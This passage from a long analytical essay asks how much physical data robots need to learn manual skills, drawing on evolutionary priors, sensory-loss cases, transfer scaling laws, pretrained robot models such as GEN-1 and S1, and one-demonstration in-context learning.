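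Such a simple rule doesn't produce a useful skill, but somewhat longer ones can. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues trained a small network to act as a genome. It receives the labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair sets all the larger network's weights. The larger network is then tested on a task without being trained itself.

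In handwritten digit recognition, a genome 322 times smaller than the network it produced gave that network 94% accuracy on its first attempt, compared with 98% after full training. In the video game BeamRider, performance stayed nearly perfect up to about 3,500-fold compression. In a physics simulation, an animal-like body with eight joints ran well on its first attempt after 4.9-fold compression, and only somewhat worse after stronger compression.

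These genomes gave the networks a head start but did not make them learn faster. On an image-recognition task, a network that began at 76% improved from there at the same rate as one that had reached 76% by training. But when Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by half for a simulated runner, the version built from the small genome adapted faster than one that kept a full copy of the trained weights. The full copy had learned odd tricks, such as sliding along on its back, and had to unlearn them first.

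Fixing every connection in the brain would take far more compression than any of these networks did, but evolution doesn't have to do this, because a small prior can be very useful. In the earlier example from learning theory, 1,000 bits of prior knowledge, less than a millionth of the genome, cut the number of samples needed by a factor of about 230. The size of the genome therefore rules out an inborn copy of an adult brain, but not strong inborn knowledge about bodies and objects. Newborn foals are good evidence that such knowledge exists.

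Patel's account fits modern skills better. Evolution could build in only what many generations of ancestors needed, and those ancestors did not drive cars or fit threaded pipes. People learning these skills must rely on what they have already learned in life and on general knowledge about objects and hands, some of which may be inborn.

### Missing senses

People may also learn quickly because they see and hear so much. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through all the senses by adulthood, far more than the 200 million from language. But people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than hearing people. Byrnes makes the same argument about deafblind people, and guesses that sight supplies more than 99% of the data that reaches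 the brain.

This is strong evidence that large amounts of visual and auditory data are not what makes people intelligent. It is weaker evidence about manual skill, because a blind child still grips, drops and bumps into things all day. Blindness removes most of the sensory data but very few of the hours of physical contact, and robot datasets contain little contact. Blind people learn to cook, type and play the piano, so manual skill evidently doesn't require video, but it might still require years of touching things.

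People who can see but can't feel would be a closer test. The best-known case is Ian Waterman, whom the neurologist Jonathan Cole described in *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991). After an illness at 19, Waterman lost all sense of touch and limb position below the neck, but his muscles still worked. At first he could not control his limbs at all. He took well over a year to learn to walk again, by watching his legs and thinking about each movement.

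Waterman was an intelligent adult with 19 years of experience of the same body, yet he needed many months to learn to control it with different feedback. That counts against the idea that general intelligence can master any body in an afternoon. People can learn to operate a robot remotely within hours, but they still have normal feeling in the hands that hold the controls. But Waterman's problem was harder than a robot's, because he had lost his most useful sensors and his remaining feedback was slow and required constant attention.

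Waterman could draw on what he had learned before the illness. *The Role of PIEZO2 in Human Mechanosensation* (Chesler and colleagues, 2016) describes two young patients who had inherited a fault in a gene needed for touch and body sense, and had very little of either. They could still walk, talk and write, but their movements were poorly coordinated and became much worse when they couldn't see. Sight can evidently replace a good deal of missing touch, even in someone who never had normal touch to learn from. This is mildly encouraging for robots that learn mainly from cameras, but the patients had many years of practice and still moved clumsily.

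### Where an AI could get the same knowledge

If prior knowledge explains most of how quickly people and animals learn a new movement, an AI has to get that knowledge from somewhere. Zador describes evolution as a kind of slow learning that drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals. Giving a machine an equally useful start wouldn't require repeating all of that, because whatever evolution passed on to each person through the genome fits in 750 megabytes. The difficulty is finding the right 750 megabytes, or something that works as well.

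Some of this knowledge is easy to find. Text and pictures all over the internet show that keys open doors and people climb ladders, the kinds of cues that Dubey and colleagues hid. Inborn patterns for walking are tuned to a particular body, so a robot needs its own, which engineers could try to produce in simulation. The feel of a screw starting to cross-thread or a glass starting to slip is harder to find in recordings.

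A human childhood contains a lot of such contact, though not by industrial standards. A thousand robots working round the clock could log 90,000 hours, the waking time of a 16-year-old, in less than four days. The largest teleoperation collections in Jang's figures are already about as long as a childhood, but the robots trained on them are still much less capable with their hands than a 16-year-old.

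The number of hours therefore can't fully explain human skill. Part of the difference may come from the recordings, since a child chooses what to try and feels what happens, while a teleoperator usually follows instructions and often can't feel what happens. The rest would have to come from what children know at birth or how they learn, and more hours of the same recordings wouldn't directly provide either.

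## How pretraining on physical data changes the cost of a new skill

Engineers try to give robots some of a child's head start by pretraining their networks on recordings of many other tasks. They hope that increasing P, the hours of earlier experience, will reduce m, the extra hours each new skill takes. The added pretraining is worthwhile only if enough of what the network learned from it carries over to the new task.

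### What carries over

Picking up a mug and picking up a screwdriver involve many of the same steps. The gripper has to approach from a side with room for the fingers, close hard enough to hold the object, and try again if it slips. A network pretrained on thousands of tasks can learn these steps once and reuse them. Fine-tuning then connects them to a new goal and a particular robot. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* explains that fine-tuning also adapts the network to details such as where the robot's cameras sit and how often it receives commands.

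*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that pretraining on varied recordings from many robots taught Physical Intelligence's π0 model to be robust and to recover from mistakes, while fine-tuning on carefully chosen demonstrations made it precise. Pretraining matters for recovery because flawless demonstrations don't show what to do after a mistake.

*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) compared several ways of starting a new task. A pretrained model given one demonstration could roughly do the task. A policy built on general-purpose image features could not, and neither could one that received the exact state of the scene instead of images. The pretrained model also failed without the demonstration, because it had no other indication of what the task was. Pretraining therefore mostly supplied knowledge of how to act, which better vision could not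 replace. Even with the demonstration, the model needed practice to control the robot reliably.

Some useful knowledge requires no physical data. *Improving Imitation Learning Efficiency for Manipulation through Geometric Prior Pretraining* (2026) pretrained policies on synthetic scenes without textures or backgrounds, in which a plain cube replaced the hand. On many combinations of robot and task, these policies did better early in fine-tuning than policies trained from scratch. The geometry of reaching for an object is evidently easy to supply, though such scenes contain little information about what happens after contact.

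### A formula from language models

Researchers at OpenAI worked out how to measure the saving from pretraining before robots had enough data to try it. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained networks to predict Python code. Some started from random weights and others had already learned to predict English text. For each pretrained network, they worked out how much additional Python a network of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

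D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β.

D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of parameters. The exponent α describes how the saving grows with more fine-tuning data, β describes how it grows with a larger network, and k sets the overall scale. For the step from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. For a network with 100 million parameters, the formula gives these savings:

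| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Extra Python that pretraining is worth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 165 million | 1,650 |
| 1 million | 250 million | 250 |
| 10 million | 380 million | 38 |

Pretraining here is close to a fixed head start, because a hundred times more Python only slightly more than doubles D_T. It therefore helps a lot when data is scarce and much less when data is plentiful. With ample data, small pretrained networks even ended up worse than networks trained from scratch, a problem that Hernandez and colleagues call ossification and compare to an athlete's bad habits.

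The formula held only when fine-tuning data was scarce, and Hernandez and colleagues tested it only on Python. A later paper, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), uses a different one:

loss = (G + A·p^(−a)) · f^(−b) + E,

where p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants. More pretraining shrinks the term with A but leaves G alone. A little algebra shows that pretraining then multiplies the value of the fine-tuning data by the same factor however much of it there is, and that this factor can never exceed ((G + A)/G)^(1/b).

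The two formulas make different predictions for robots. If pretraining is a head start, its benefit should fade as demonstrations accumulate, but if it is a multiplier, a pretrained robot should keep its advantage. In the second formula, G also measures what a robot can learn only from data on the task itself.

### One hour of robot data

The robotics company Generalist trained its GEN-0 model, released in November 2025, on about 270,000 hours of recordings, and GEN-1, released in April 2026, on more than 500,000. The recordings come from devices that people wear during ordinary activities, and none come from robots. Generalist then fine-tuned each model on about one hour of robot data per task.

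| Task | Success without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

In that hour, GEN-1 had to adapt to the robot's body as well as the task. It also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models, and packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help.

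The comparison between GEN-0 and the same network without pretraining gives the clearest evidence that pretraining helps, with the average success rate rising from 19% without it to 64% with it. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret because GEN-1 had more data, more computing power, new training techniques and reinforcement learning from its own experience. Generalist also chose which tasks to show, calls them simple, and says that some others it tried did not reach 99%. Most of the tasks shown repeat one job at a workstation, whereas a plumber's work usually varies more from job to job.

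*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) shows more clearly how the benefit grows with data. Researchers at the electronics company Xiaomi pretrained a model on more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper data, then trained it on about 10,000 hours of further recordings, including 7,200 hours from the company's own robots. To save computing power, they measured the effect of scale on a smaller set of about 20,000 hours. They tested robots in unfamiliar homes on four tasks covered in the later training, such as putting away shoes and tidying a sofa.

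| Handheld-gripper data | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours of data raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, and the last 10,000 raised it by six. If every further doubling also added six points, getting from 75% to 99% would take four more doublings, for a total of 320,000 hours. Gains usually shrink as success approaches 100%, so the real figure could be much higher. A larger network also helped. With all 20,000 hours, success rose from 61% with 2.6 billion parameters to 79% with 10.5 billion.

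Xiaomi's researchers also fine-tuned the full model on four tasks that were not in its robot data, including refilling a printer and loading laundry. With an average of nine hours of data per task, it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5, the successor to π0. With 36 hours per task, Xiaomi Robotics reports 85% and 53%. So π0.5 did worse with 36 hours per task than Xiaomi's model did with nine, and the gap between them only narrowed from 35 to 32 percentage points with the extra data. Pretraining therefore seems to reduce the data a new task needs by some factor rather than by a fixed number of hours. But each score is based on only ten attempts per task, and success at refilling the printer fell from 70% to 60% with the extra data.

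Some of the extra data needed for a new skill goes into learning the robot's body, and that amount may be falling to zero for robots of a familiar type. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduces Dream-1, a world-action model, which predicts both the robot's actions and how the scene will change. It can control many two-armed robots with simple grippers without any data from them. Dream Labs shows it working on 27 such robots in simulation and on several real ones, including the PR2, an 18-year-old research robot. In February 2026, the team's earlier model still needed 30 minutes of data from a new robot before it could use that robot for unfamiliar tasks.

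Dream Labs picked the clips, so they show what the model can do but not how often it succeeds. The robots also have similar bodies. Even so, this kind of transfer weakens the idea that every new robot design needs its own large dataset. Newer systems such as GEN-1.5 and Skild S1 also need less data to learn a new task, in some cases only a single demonstration.

### Learning from video of people

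Video from head-mounted cameras is cheaper still, if robots can learn from it.

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, working at Physical Intelligence, fine-tuned π0.5 on robot data for familiar tasks together with three to five hours of video of people doing something new. For example, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the video showed anyone sorting them by colour. The robot put 57% of the eggs in the right carton without the video, little better than chance, and 78% with it. Adding video also raised success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen from 32% to 71%.

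The human video helped only if the model had already learned from varied robot data. It brought no benefit with no robot pretraining or with a quarter of the variety. The benefit became clear at three quarters of the variety and grew when the pretraining included other kinds of robot. Kareer and colleagues also found that a poorly pretrained network represented human and robot recordings in separate clusters, while in a well-pretrained network they overlapped. A model may therefore need a good deal of expensive robot data before it can learn much from a few hours of human video, which is cheaper to collect.

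In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia pretrained a model on 20,854 hours of human video before giving it any robot data, then fine-tuned it to control a robot hand with 22 joints. They used 100 robot demonstrations for most tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap or separating one playing card from a deck. The average task-completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. Training on four hours of robot data matched to similar human recordings greatly improved performance on unfamiliar tasks. With that step, the robot folded a shirt in 88% of attempts after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones.

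They also fitted a formula to the model's error in predicting human hand movements,

error = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(D).

D is given in hours, but the error would then be negative at 20,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range tested, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002. At that rate the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the decline must level off before then. Jang estimates that robotics firms now have 1 to 9 million hours of video, a range that includes 3 million.

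*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study, found a much smaller benefit. It kept about 350 hours of robot data fixed and increased the human recordings from 1% to 100% of roughly 1,850 hours. Success in a simulated kitchen rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. Each figure comes from 240 attempts, so either rise could be due to chance, although both models improved and their errors on robot data also fell.

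The extra recordings cut errors in the robot's predicted wrist position by 10% to 20%, but they did not consistently improve predictions of how the wrist should turn or how the fingers should move. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because human and robot hands differ too much and software reads finger positions too inaccurately from video. Zheng and colleagues found that leaving finger movements out of pretraining badly hurt performance, so video contains some useful information about fingers. But video seems much more useful for teaching a robot where to reach than how to handle what it touches, and skilled manual work depends heavily on handling.

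### When a robot can do without pretraining

A robot may need very little data to learn one narrow task, even without robot pretraining. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained a cheap robot arm to pick up a green ball, ignoring two red ones, and drop it in a basket. Cowling compared a fine-tuned π0.5 with ACT, a policy trained from scratch except for an image network already trained on ordinary photographs. Each demonstration lasted about 17 seconds.

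| Demonstrations | Total length | ACT successes out of 40 | π0.5 successes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 minutes | 1 | 16 |
| 25 | 7 minutes | 11 | 28 |
| 50 | 14 minutes | 18 | 27 |
| 100 | 28 minutes | 37 | 30 |
| 200 | 57 minutes | 35 | 29 |

Pretraining helped a great deal with 12 or 25 demonstrations and made no measurable difference with 100 or more, as one would expect from a head start. ACT's lead at the end could be chance. π0.5 may also have stopped improving because Cowling trained it for only 6,000 steps, when 20,000 to 30,000 is usual. It nearly always reached the ball, so its remaining failures were mostly in grasping.

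ACT's 28 minutes covered only one skill, on one table, with the same three balls. Training a policy to handle more variety this way is harder. *SimVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5, fine-tuned on demonstrations from one setting, did much worse when researchers changed the positions or appearance of things, and that increasing the demonstrations from 50 to 200 helped little. On a set of tasks in *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), pretrained policies generally still beat policies trained from scratch when both had the same 500 demonstrations. The point at which pretraining stops helping therefore depends on how varied the work is.

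How engineers train a model can matter more than how much data they have. Cowling first fine-tuned π0.5 by adjusting less than 0.1% of its weights, and the model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. It succeeded in 130 of 200 when Cowling used the same demonstrations to adjust about a sixth of the weights. Another policy rarely started moving because each demonstration began with the operator sitting still for a few seconds. Cutting those seconds solved most of the problem, even though it left less data.

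*How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) also found large differences between pretrained models. In simulation, π0.5 needed only a fifth to half as many demonstrations as π0, which has the same architecture and differs mainly in its pretraining. With hundreds of demonstrations, the difference nearly disappeared on two of the four sets of tasks. But more pretraining does not guarantee a lower m. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 needed fewer demonstrations than its two successors on three of the four sets, even though the successors had more pretraining data and did better without fine-tuning.

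These results lend some support to the view that smarter learners need far less physical data. If changing the settings can raise performance from 4% to 65%, some of today's apparent need for data comes from poor training methods, which automated researchers could improve. But Cowling found the problems by running real robots through 1,340 attempts in 17 days.

### Are robots 100,000 years behind?

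Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap, based on how long a person would take to read and view a large model's training data, suggests that pretraining for robots has barely begun. A rough calculation for text gives a similar figure. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would read about 130 million words a year, or 13 trillion words (about 18 trillion tokens) in 100,000 years. Potter notes that the largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens.

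Reading time is an odd unit for comparing text with movement. In one second, a person reads about four words, while Cowling's robot arm recorded 60 images and 30 sets of joint positions. The robot's recording contains far more raw data, but most of the images are nearly identical to the ones before, so data volume is no better than reading time as a guide to how much a learner can use.

The comparison also leaves out the fact that most robot models have already learned from much of that text and those images, so they don't have to learn the same things again from their own experience.

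GEN-1 reached 99% on several tasks with 500,000 hours of data, or 57 years of continuous recording. That is less than a thousandth of Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years. Goldberg could fairly reply that GEN-1 has mastered only a few simple jobs, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything. According to The Robot Report, Goldberg's claim is that robots will not gain real-world skills as quickly as chatbots gained fluency. That could still be true even if the gap is much smaller than that figure.

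Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering alongside AI to make robots commercially useful now, then recording what they do at work. Dream Labs hopes for a similar cycle with cheap robots in people's homes. In both plans, much of the physical data would be a by-product of deployment, so its growth would depend on how fast companies can build and sell robots.

### Less data, or data collected earlier

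So far, pretraining has mostly moved the need for physical data earlier. GEN-1 needs about an hour of robot data for a new task because it was pretrained on half a million hours of recordings of other tasks. Those recordings are still physical data, even though they come from humans rather than robots.

Whether this reduces the total depends on the number of skills. If a skill takes M hours from scratch and m hours after pretraining, then pretraining on P hours saves data once the number of skills exceeds

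P/(M − m).

With the green ball, pretraining saved at most about 20 minutes. At that rate, it would take 1.5 million skills to offset 500,000 hours of pretraining data. If pretraining saved 1,000 hours per skill, 500 skills would be enough. Pretraining is therefore worthwhile for a robot meant to do thousands of varied jobs, but not for a machine that will do one fixed job.

Moving the data earlier could greatly affect how soon automation arrives. Ten thousand people who each recorded five hours a day would produce 500,000 hours in ten days. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that would cost $10 million, which is little for a large AI company. Finding enough different homes, workshops and tasks would take longer, but collecting this much data would delay automation by months rather than decades. The delay could be much longer if skilled trades require hundreds of times more data, which is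 possible because each additional hour of data helped less in Xiaomi's tests.

Pretrained systems can learn a new task in an hour because of prior experience, without an exceptional learning method. The data-bound side argues that people learn quickly for the same reason. But GEN-1 has already had more than five times as many hours of experience as a 16-year-old has spent awake, and it is still far less capable with its hands. A better learning method might also make P much smaller. These experiments can't show how much smaller, because the systems in them all learn in broadly the same way.

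## Robots that learn a task from one demonstration

GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each new task. In August 2026, two companies released models that attempt a new task after a single demonstration. They use in-context learning, which means adapting to a task from examples in the model's input while the weights stay the same. If this worked for every task, the extra data needed for one more skill (m) would fall from hours to minutes or even seconds. But the demonstration may only show the robot which of its existing skills to use, so success doesn't necessarily mean that it has learned a new one.

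### From a recording to a movement

In-context learning became well known through language models. Someone types a few English sentences with their French translations, then one sentence without a translation, and the model continues the pattern. For a robot, the example is a recording of the task, either a video of a person or a full record of what a gripper saw and did. An in-context policy has the form

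action = π(D, h; w),

where π is the network, D is the demonstration, h is what the robot has recently sensed and done, and w stands for the weights. Fine-tuning changes w for every new task. In-context learning changes only D.

A typical run has four steps:

1. A person records the task once, and a program places the recording in the network's input along with the live camera images.
2. The network infers the goal. This can be difficult because, as Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICLR*, the same actions may fit different objectives. Someone who moves a red cup to the left might be sorting by colour or just clearing a space.
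3. The network matches the recording to its own situation. It has to find the mug on this table that corresponds to the mug in the video, and work out where its gripper should go to do what the hand did.
4. The network outputs the next short stretch of movement, checks the cameras again, and continues until it has finished the task.

The network learns the second and third steps in pretraining, without engineers programming them. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* explains how this worked for S1, one of the two models released in August. In each training episode, a demonstration was the only indication of the task, and it could come from a different scene, camera angle or body. To predict the right actions, the network had to infer the demonstrator's goal and how it applied to the robot.

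Patel (Austin Patel of Stanford, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel), Pekarek and colleagues (2026), in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, examined how a much smaller network uses a demonstration. Their Behavior Prompting Policy learned to copy drawings onto boards at different angles. At each moment, the network gave most weight to the part of the demonstration that best matched the drawing so far. It took the next movements from there and adjusted them to the board's angle. When the researchers erased part of a drawing midway, the network's attention jumped back to the matching earlier point and then moved forward. In tasks such as moving bowls, attention went from one milestone, such as an object to pick up, to the next.

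The details of the recording matter. The drawings got worse when Patel and colleagues removed the demonstrator's actions from the prompt or kept fewer than one image per second. Most prompts also leave out contact forces. *Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026) notes that similar methods emphasise images and movements, and it adds a record of how these forces change over time.

### Ten short tasks

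Generalist AI's GEN-1.5, the successor to GEN-1, has a 30-second memory, and the demonstration takes up part of it. People can record the demonstration with a pair of handheld grippers or reuse a recording of the robot. The company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports average results for ten short tasks, including opening jars, handling zips and taking money out of a wallet.

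| What the model received | Training on the task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | None | 59% |
| 5 minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations | 10 gradient steps | 83% |

Earlier robot models could take tens of thousands of gradient steps (single adjustments of the weights during training) to learn a task. Ten gradient steps with 25 to 100 times as much data cut the failure rate from 41% to 17%. In some cases, a single demonstration in the input worked better than one to five gradient steps on the same data.

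Generalist AI did not train the model for this ability. Pretraining used randomly chosen, continuous stretches of activity in homes, warehouses and factories, and never included a separate demonstration spliced in front of live images. One possible explanation, the company suggests, is that physical work is repetitive. Someone who packs boxes all day makes nearly the same movements for each one, so a network can predict the next movement better if it uses what happened with the previous box. The model could then use a demonstration in its input the same way.

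The model can also combine demonstrations. Given one recording of someone unzipping a pouch and another of someone taking money out of it, the robot did both in a row and added linking movements that neither recording contained. Recordings from a simulator also worked as demonstrations, although the model's pretraining included no simulated data.

These are promising results for tasks that last a few seconds. Generalist AI calls the tasks simple and says skills learned from one demonstration are more brittle than those learned by fine-tuning. A robot that fails to open a jar two times in five is not ready to help a plumber, but it has a useful starting point for further practice.

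### Video against words

S1 attempts much longer tasks. Skild AI shows it potting a plant, making pour-over coffee, cooking pancakes and assembling a kit. None of these tasks was in its training data, and some last up to ten minutes. For the plant, a person recorded a single head-camera video lasting about six minutes, and the robot started work about five minutes after the recording ended.

The company also ran a controlled comparison, the most direct test so far of how much a demonstration adds. It trained pairs of policies on the same data with the same computing power, and the networks in each pair differed only in the part that reads the prompt. One policy received a video of the task, and the other received an instruction in words. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 hours.

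| Test | Prompted by video | Prompted by language |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks seen in training, after 1,000 hours | 43% | 53% |
| Unseen tasks, after 100,000 hours | 66% | 9% |

Language did better than video on familiar tasks when data was scarce. A few words can identify a task the policy has been trained on, while a video contains thousands of irrelevant details that a policy with little training can treat as important. With more data, video overtook language on these tasks too. Video's advantage was very large on unseen tasks, because a policy that has never connected words such as "flip the pancake" to an action can't use them to determine how to move the robot's wrist. Skild AI adds that language is often too coarse to describe an unfamiliar sequence of familiar movements. More detailed instructions might therefore have narrowed the gap somewhat.

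The percentages are average success rates per step, not the share of tasks that the robot finished. Graders scored each step separately, and when the robot failed at one, a person corrected the problem so that it could attempt the next. If a task had ten steps and each succeeded independently 66% of the time, the robot would finish it without help in only 0.66^10, or about 1.6%, of attempts. The true figure could be higher if most failures come from a few hard tasks, or lower if each task has one step that the robot nearly always gets wrong. Step scores are still a fair way to compare two policies, but a customer who wants a potted plant needs the robot to complete every step.

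### When the pretraining pays for itself

Skild AI then tested how much fine-tuning the language-prompted policy needed to catch up, using between 1 and 2,000 teleoperated episodes of the unseen tasks. The policy needed roughly 380 episodes to reach 66%, the video-prompted policy's score with one demonstration. The company estimated that number from the measured points on either side. With 2,000 episodes, the policy reached 86%. *HOST* (2026), which introduces another system that learns from human videos averaging 29 seconds, reports that earlier one-video methods did substantially worse than fine-tuning. S1 with one video also does worse than fine-tuning on 2,000 episodes, but fine-tuning now takes hundreds of episodes to match it.

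This makes it possible to estimate when 100,000 hours of pretraining repay themselves. As before, pretraining saves data overall once the number of skills exceeds P/(M − m), where M is the number of hours a skill takes without it. Suppose an episode lasts 5 minutes. Then 380 episodes take 1,900 minutes, or about 32 hours. The single demonstration takes a few minutes, which is small enough to ignore, so the break-even point is

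100,000 / 32 ≈ 3,200 tasks.

The assumed length of an episode makes a big difference:

| Minutes per episode | Hours saved per task | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | about 16,000 |
| 5 | 32 | about 3,200 |
| 10 | 63 | about 1,600 |

The calculation probably understates the saving per task, because the policy that needed 380 episodes had itself had 100,000 hours of pretraining. A policy without pretraining would presumably need more episodes, so the pretraining would break even after fewer tasks. But the experiment used only part of the company's data, which its chief executive, Deepak Pathak, puts at millions of hours. If S1 needed two million hours to work as well as it does, the break-even point at 5 minutes an episode would be about 63,000 tasks. However, an hour of head-camera video costs much less than an hour of teleoperation, so the company would recover its money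 before it had saved as many hours of teleoperation as it had collected of video.

Whether 3,200 tasks is a lot depends on what counts as a task. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) counts unzipping a particular round pink handbag as one task. By that standard, one household contains thousands. If unzipping any bag counts as one task, a robot might have to learn several trades to reach 3,200. Under either definition, the total includes the tasks of every customer whose robot runs the same weights.

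### Finding out what body it has

A demonstration shows a robot what to do but not how its body will respond. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a walking policy in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels. The policy receives no description of the body it controls, so it has to infer the body's properties from what happens after each command. It also keeps a record of earlier attempts, including falls.

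In simulated tests on ten existing robots absent from its training set, the policy scored 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a target. Five seconds of prior practice raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.99 for policies trained on each robot separately. A policy that knew the robot's exact dimensions but had only a short memory scored 0.78, so recent experience evidently provided useful information that the dimensions did not.

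The same weights also controlled real robots, some of which Liu and colleagues damaged on purpose. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then moved its weight back and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. When they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before swinging its thighs widely and moving forward. A robot on two legs with no ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third.

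The policy adapted within seconds to three-legged robots and robots with missing lower legs, though its training had included neither. It could do this because practice on so many bodies had taught it how to find a gait that works. This is the same kind of learning that helped people who had practised with many cursor rotations. It supports the efficient-learner side's claim that a robot could master an unfamiliar body very quickly, at least for walking. Picking up, turning and fitting objects involve many more kinds of contact, and no comparable result exists for these tasks.

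### A new skill or a new instruction

Someone who can already chop, fry and stir can cook an unfamiliar dish after watching someone make it once, because the demonstration only has to specify the task. They can't learn to juggle by watching a juggler once, since they would still have to acquire the skill.

Specifying a task takes very little information. Picking one of 1,000 familiar tasks takes about 10 bits, and choosing ten steps in order from a repertoire of 100 takes about 66. Even a short recording contains far more. Acquiring a skill from scratch can mean choosing among something like 2^1000 possible rules, which took nearly 70,000 samples in the earlier example from learning theory. If a single demonstration mostly specifies the task, learning from it shows how well a robot can use knowledge it already has, but not how fast it can gain more.

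In several results, the demonstration seems to specify which task the robot should do rather than teach it a new skill. Patel and colleagues trained their policy on only three ways of folding a sweater and compared it with one that received instructions in words. The language policy succeeded in 74 of 75 attempts and the demonstration policy in 59. In most of its failures, the demonstration policy competently carried out the wrong fold, so it had the motor skill but had misidentified the task. In their larger experiments with bowls, drawers and a stove, every unseen task combined movements that the policy had practised separately, so the experiments did not test whether one demonstration can teach a new kind of movement.

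In *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026), a robot tried to assemble toy circuits after watching a video of a person doing it once. It succeeded in six of ten attempts with layouts it had not seen, while a comparison method never succeeded. But the robot had already trained on 20 other layouts of the same toy, so the new video mainly had to show which parts went where. That training used six hours of robot data for this task, as well as human videos. RoboTTT is not strictly in-context learning, because a small set of its weights keeps changing while the robot works.

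A robot can have to infer a little or a lot from a demonstration. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) proposes tests in which a robot has to place objects it already knows how to move. In the easiest test, the demonstration only shows whether to use the left or the right bin. A harder one combines familiar rules about colour and order. In the hardest, the robot has to work out an unfamiliar rule that matches an object's size to a slot. A robot that passed the hardest test would have learned a new rule from the demonstration, but not a new movement. To find out whether a robot also gained motor skill, one would have to check how well it could make the movement before the demonstration, on a task where it already knew exactly what to do.

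Ten gradient steps changed GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15%, yet this was enough to reach 83% success. The pretrained network must have been close to one that could do each task, which suggests that it already had most of the necessary skill. Generalist AI compares the change to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". The small size of the change would be weak evidence by itself, because ten ordinary training steps can't move a large network's weights very far, whatever it learns.

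### The pancake

S1's pancake flip is the best candidate for a new skill. Pathak told Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, that the company was so suspicious of the result that it searched all its training data for any kind of flipping and found none. The robot followed the spatula's motion in the video. If the search was thorough, S1 was not selecting an action it had already practised.

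Still, the only new part of the flip may have been the spatula's path. The network had presumably learned from other tasks to hold tools, follow moving objects and turn the robot's wrist. The video supplied the path, much as the drawing demonstrations supplied unfamiliar lines for a policy that could already move a pen. Following any visible path is a useful general skill because it lets a robot perform many movements it never practised, rather than just choose among known routines. But it works only when the difficult part of a task is visible.

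Tightening a fitting without stripping its thread would be a harder test, because the robot has to respond to a change in resistance that doesn't show on camera. If it had never learned to do that, a video would give it very little to copy. GEN-1.5's prompts include the gripper's movements as well as images, so they can convey somewhat more. But a single recording shows how only one fitting behaved, and the next may resist differently.

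Skild AI also tested how far a scene could change before the policies failed. The changes came in five levels:

- Level 1 kept the same objects in the same places.
- Level 2 shifted them at random by 15 centimetres and 30 degrees.
- Level 3 shifted them by 30 centimetres and 45 degrees.
- Level 4 replaced them with different objects that had the same uses, and changed their height.
- Level 5 arranged the scene so that the robot had to do half of its actions with the other arm.

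One experiment tested a familiar task in scenes that differed from the training conditions. At level 5, the language-prompted policy's performance fell up to three times as much as the video-prompted policy's. A suitable video could therefore guide the robot through arrangements it had not practised for that task. Another experiment kept the training conditions fixed and changed how much the scene differed from the video. The video-prompted policy handled new positions and even new objects, but its performance dropped sharply when it had to switch arms.

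S1 can adjust the path to a different object half a step away, but it depends on the video for the overall plan. It often failed when it had to switch hands. A person who had watched someone pour coffee with the right hand could work out how to do it with the left, and a robot that had learned the skill flexibly should be able to do the same.

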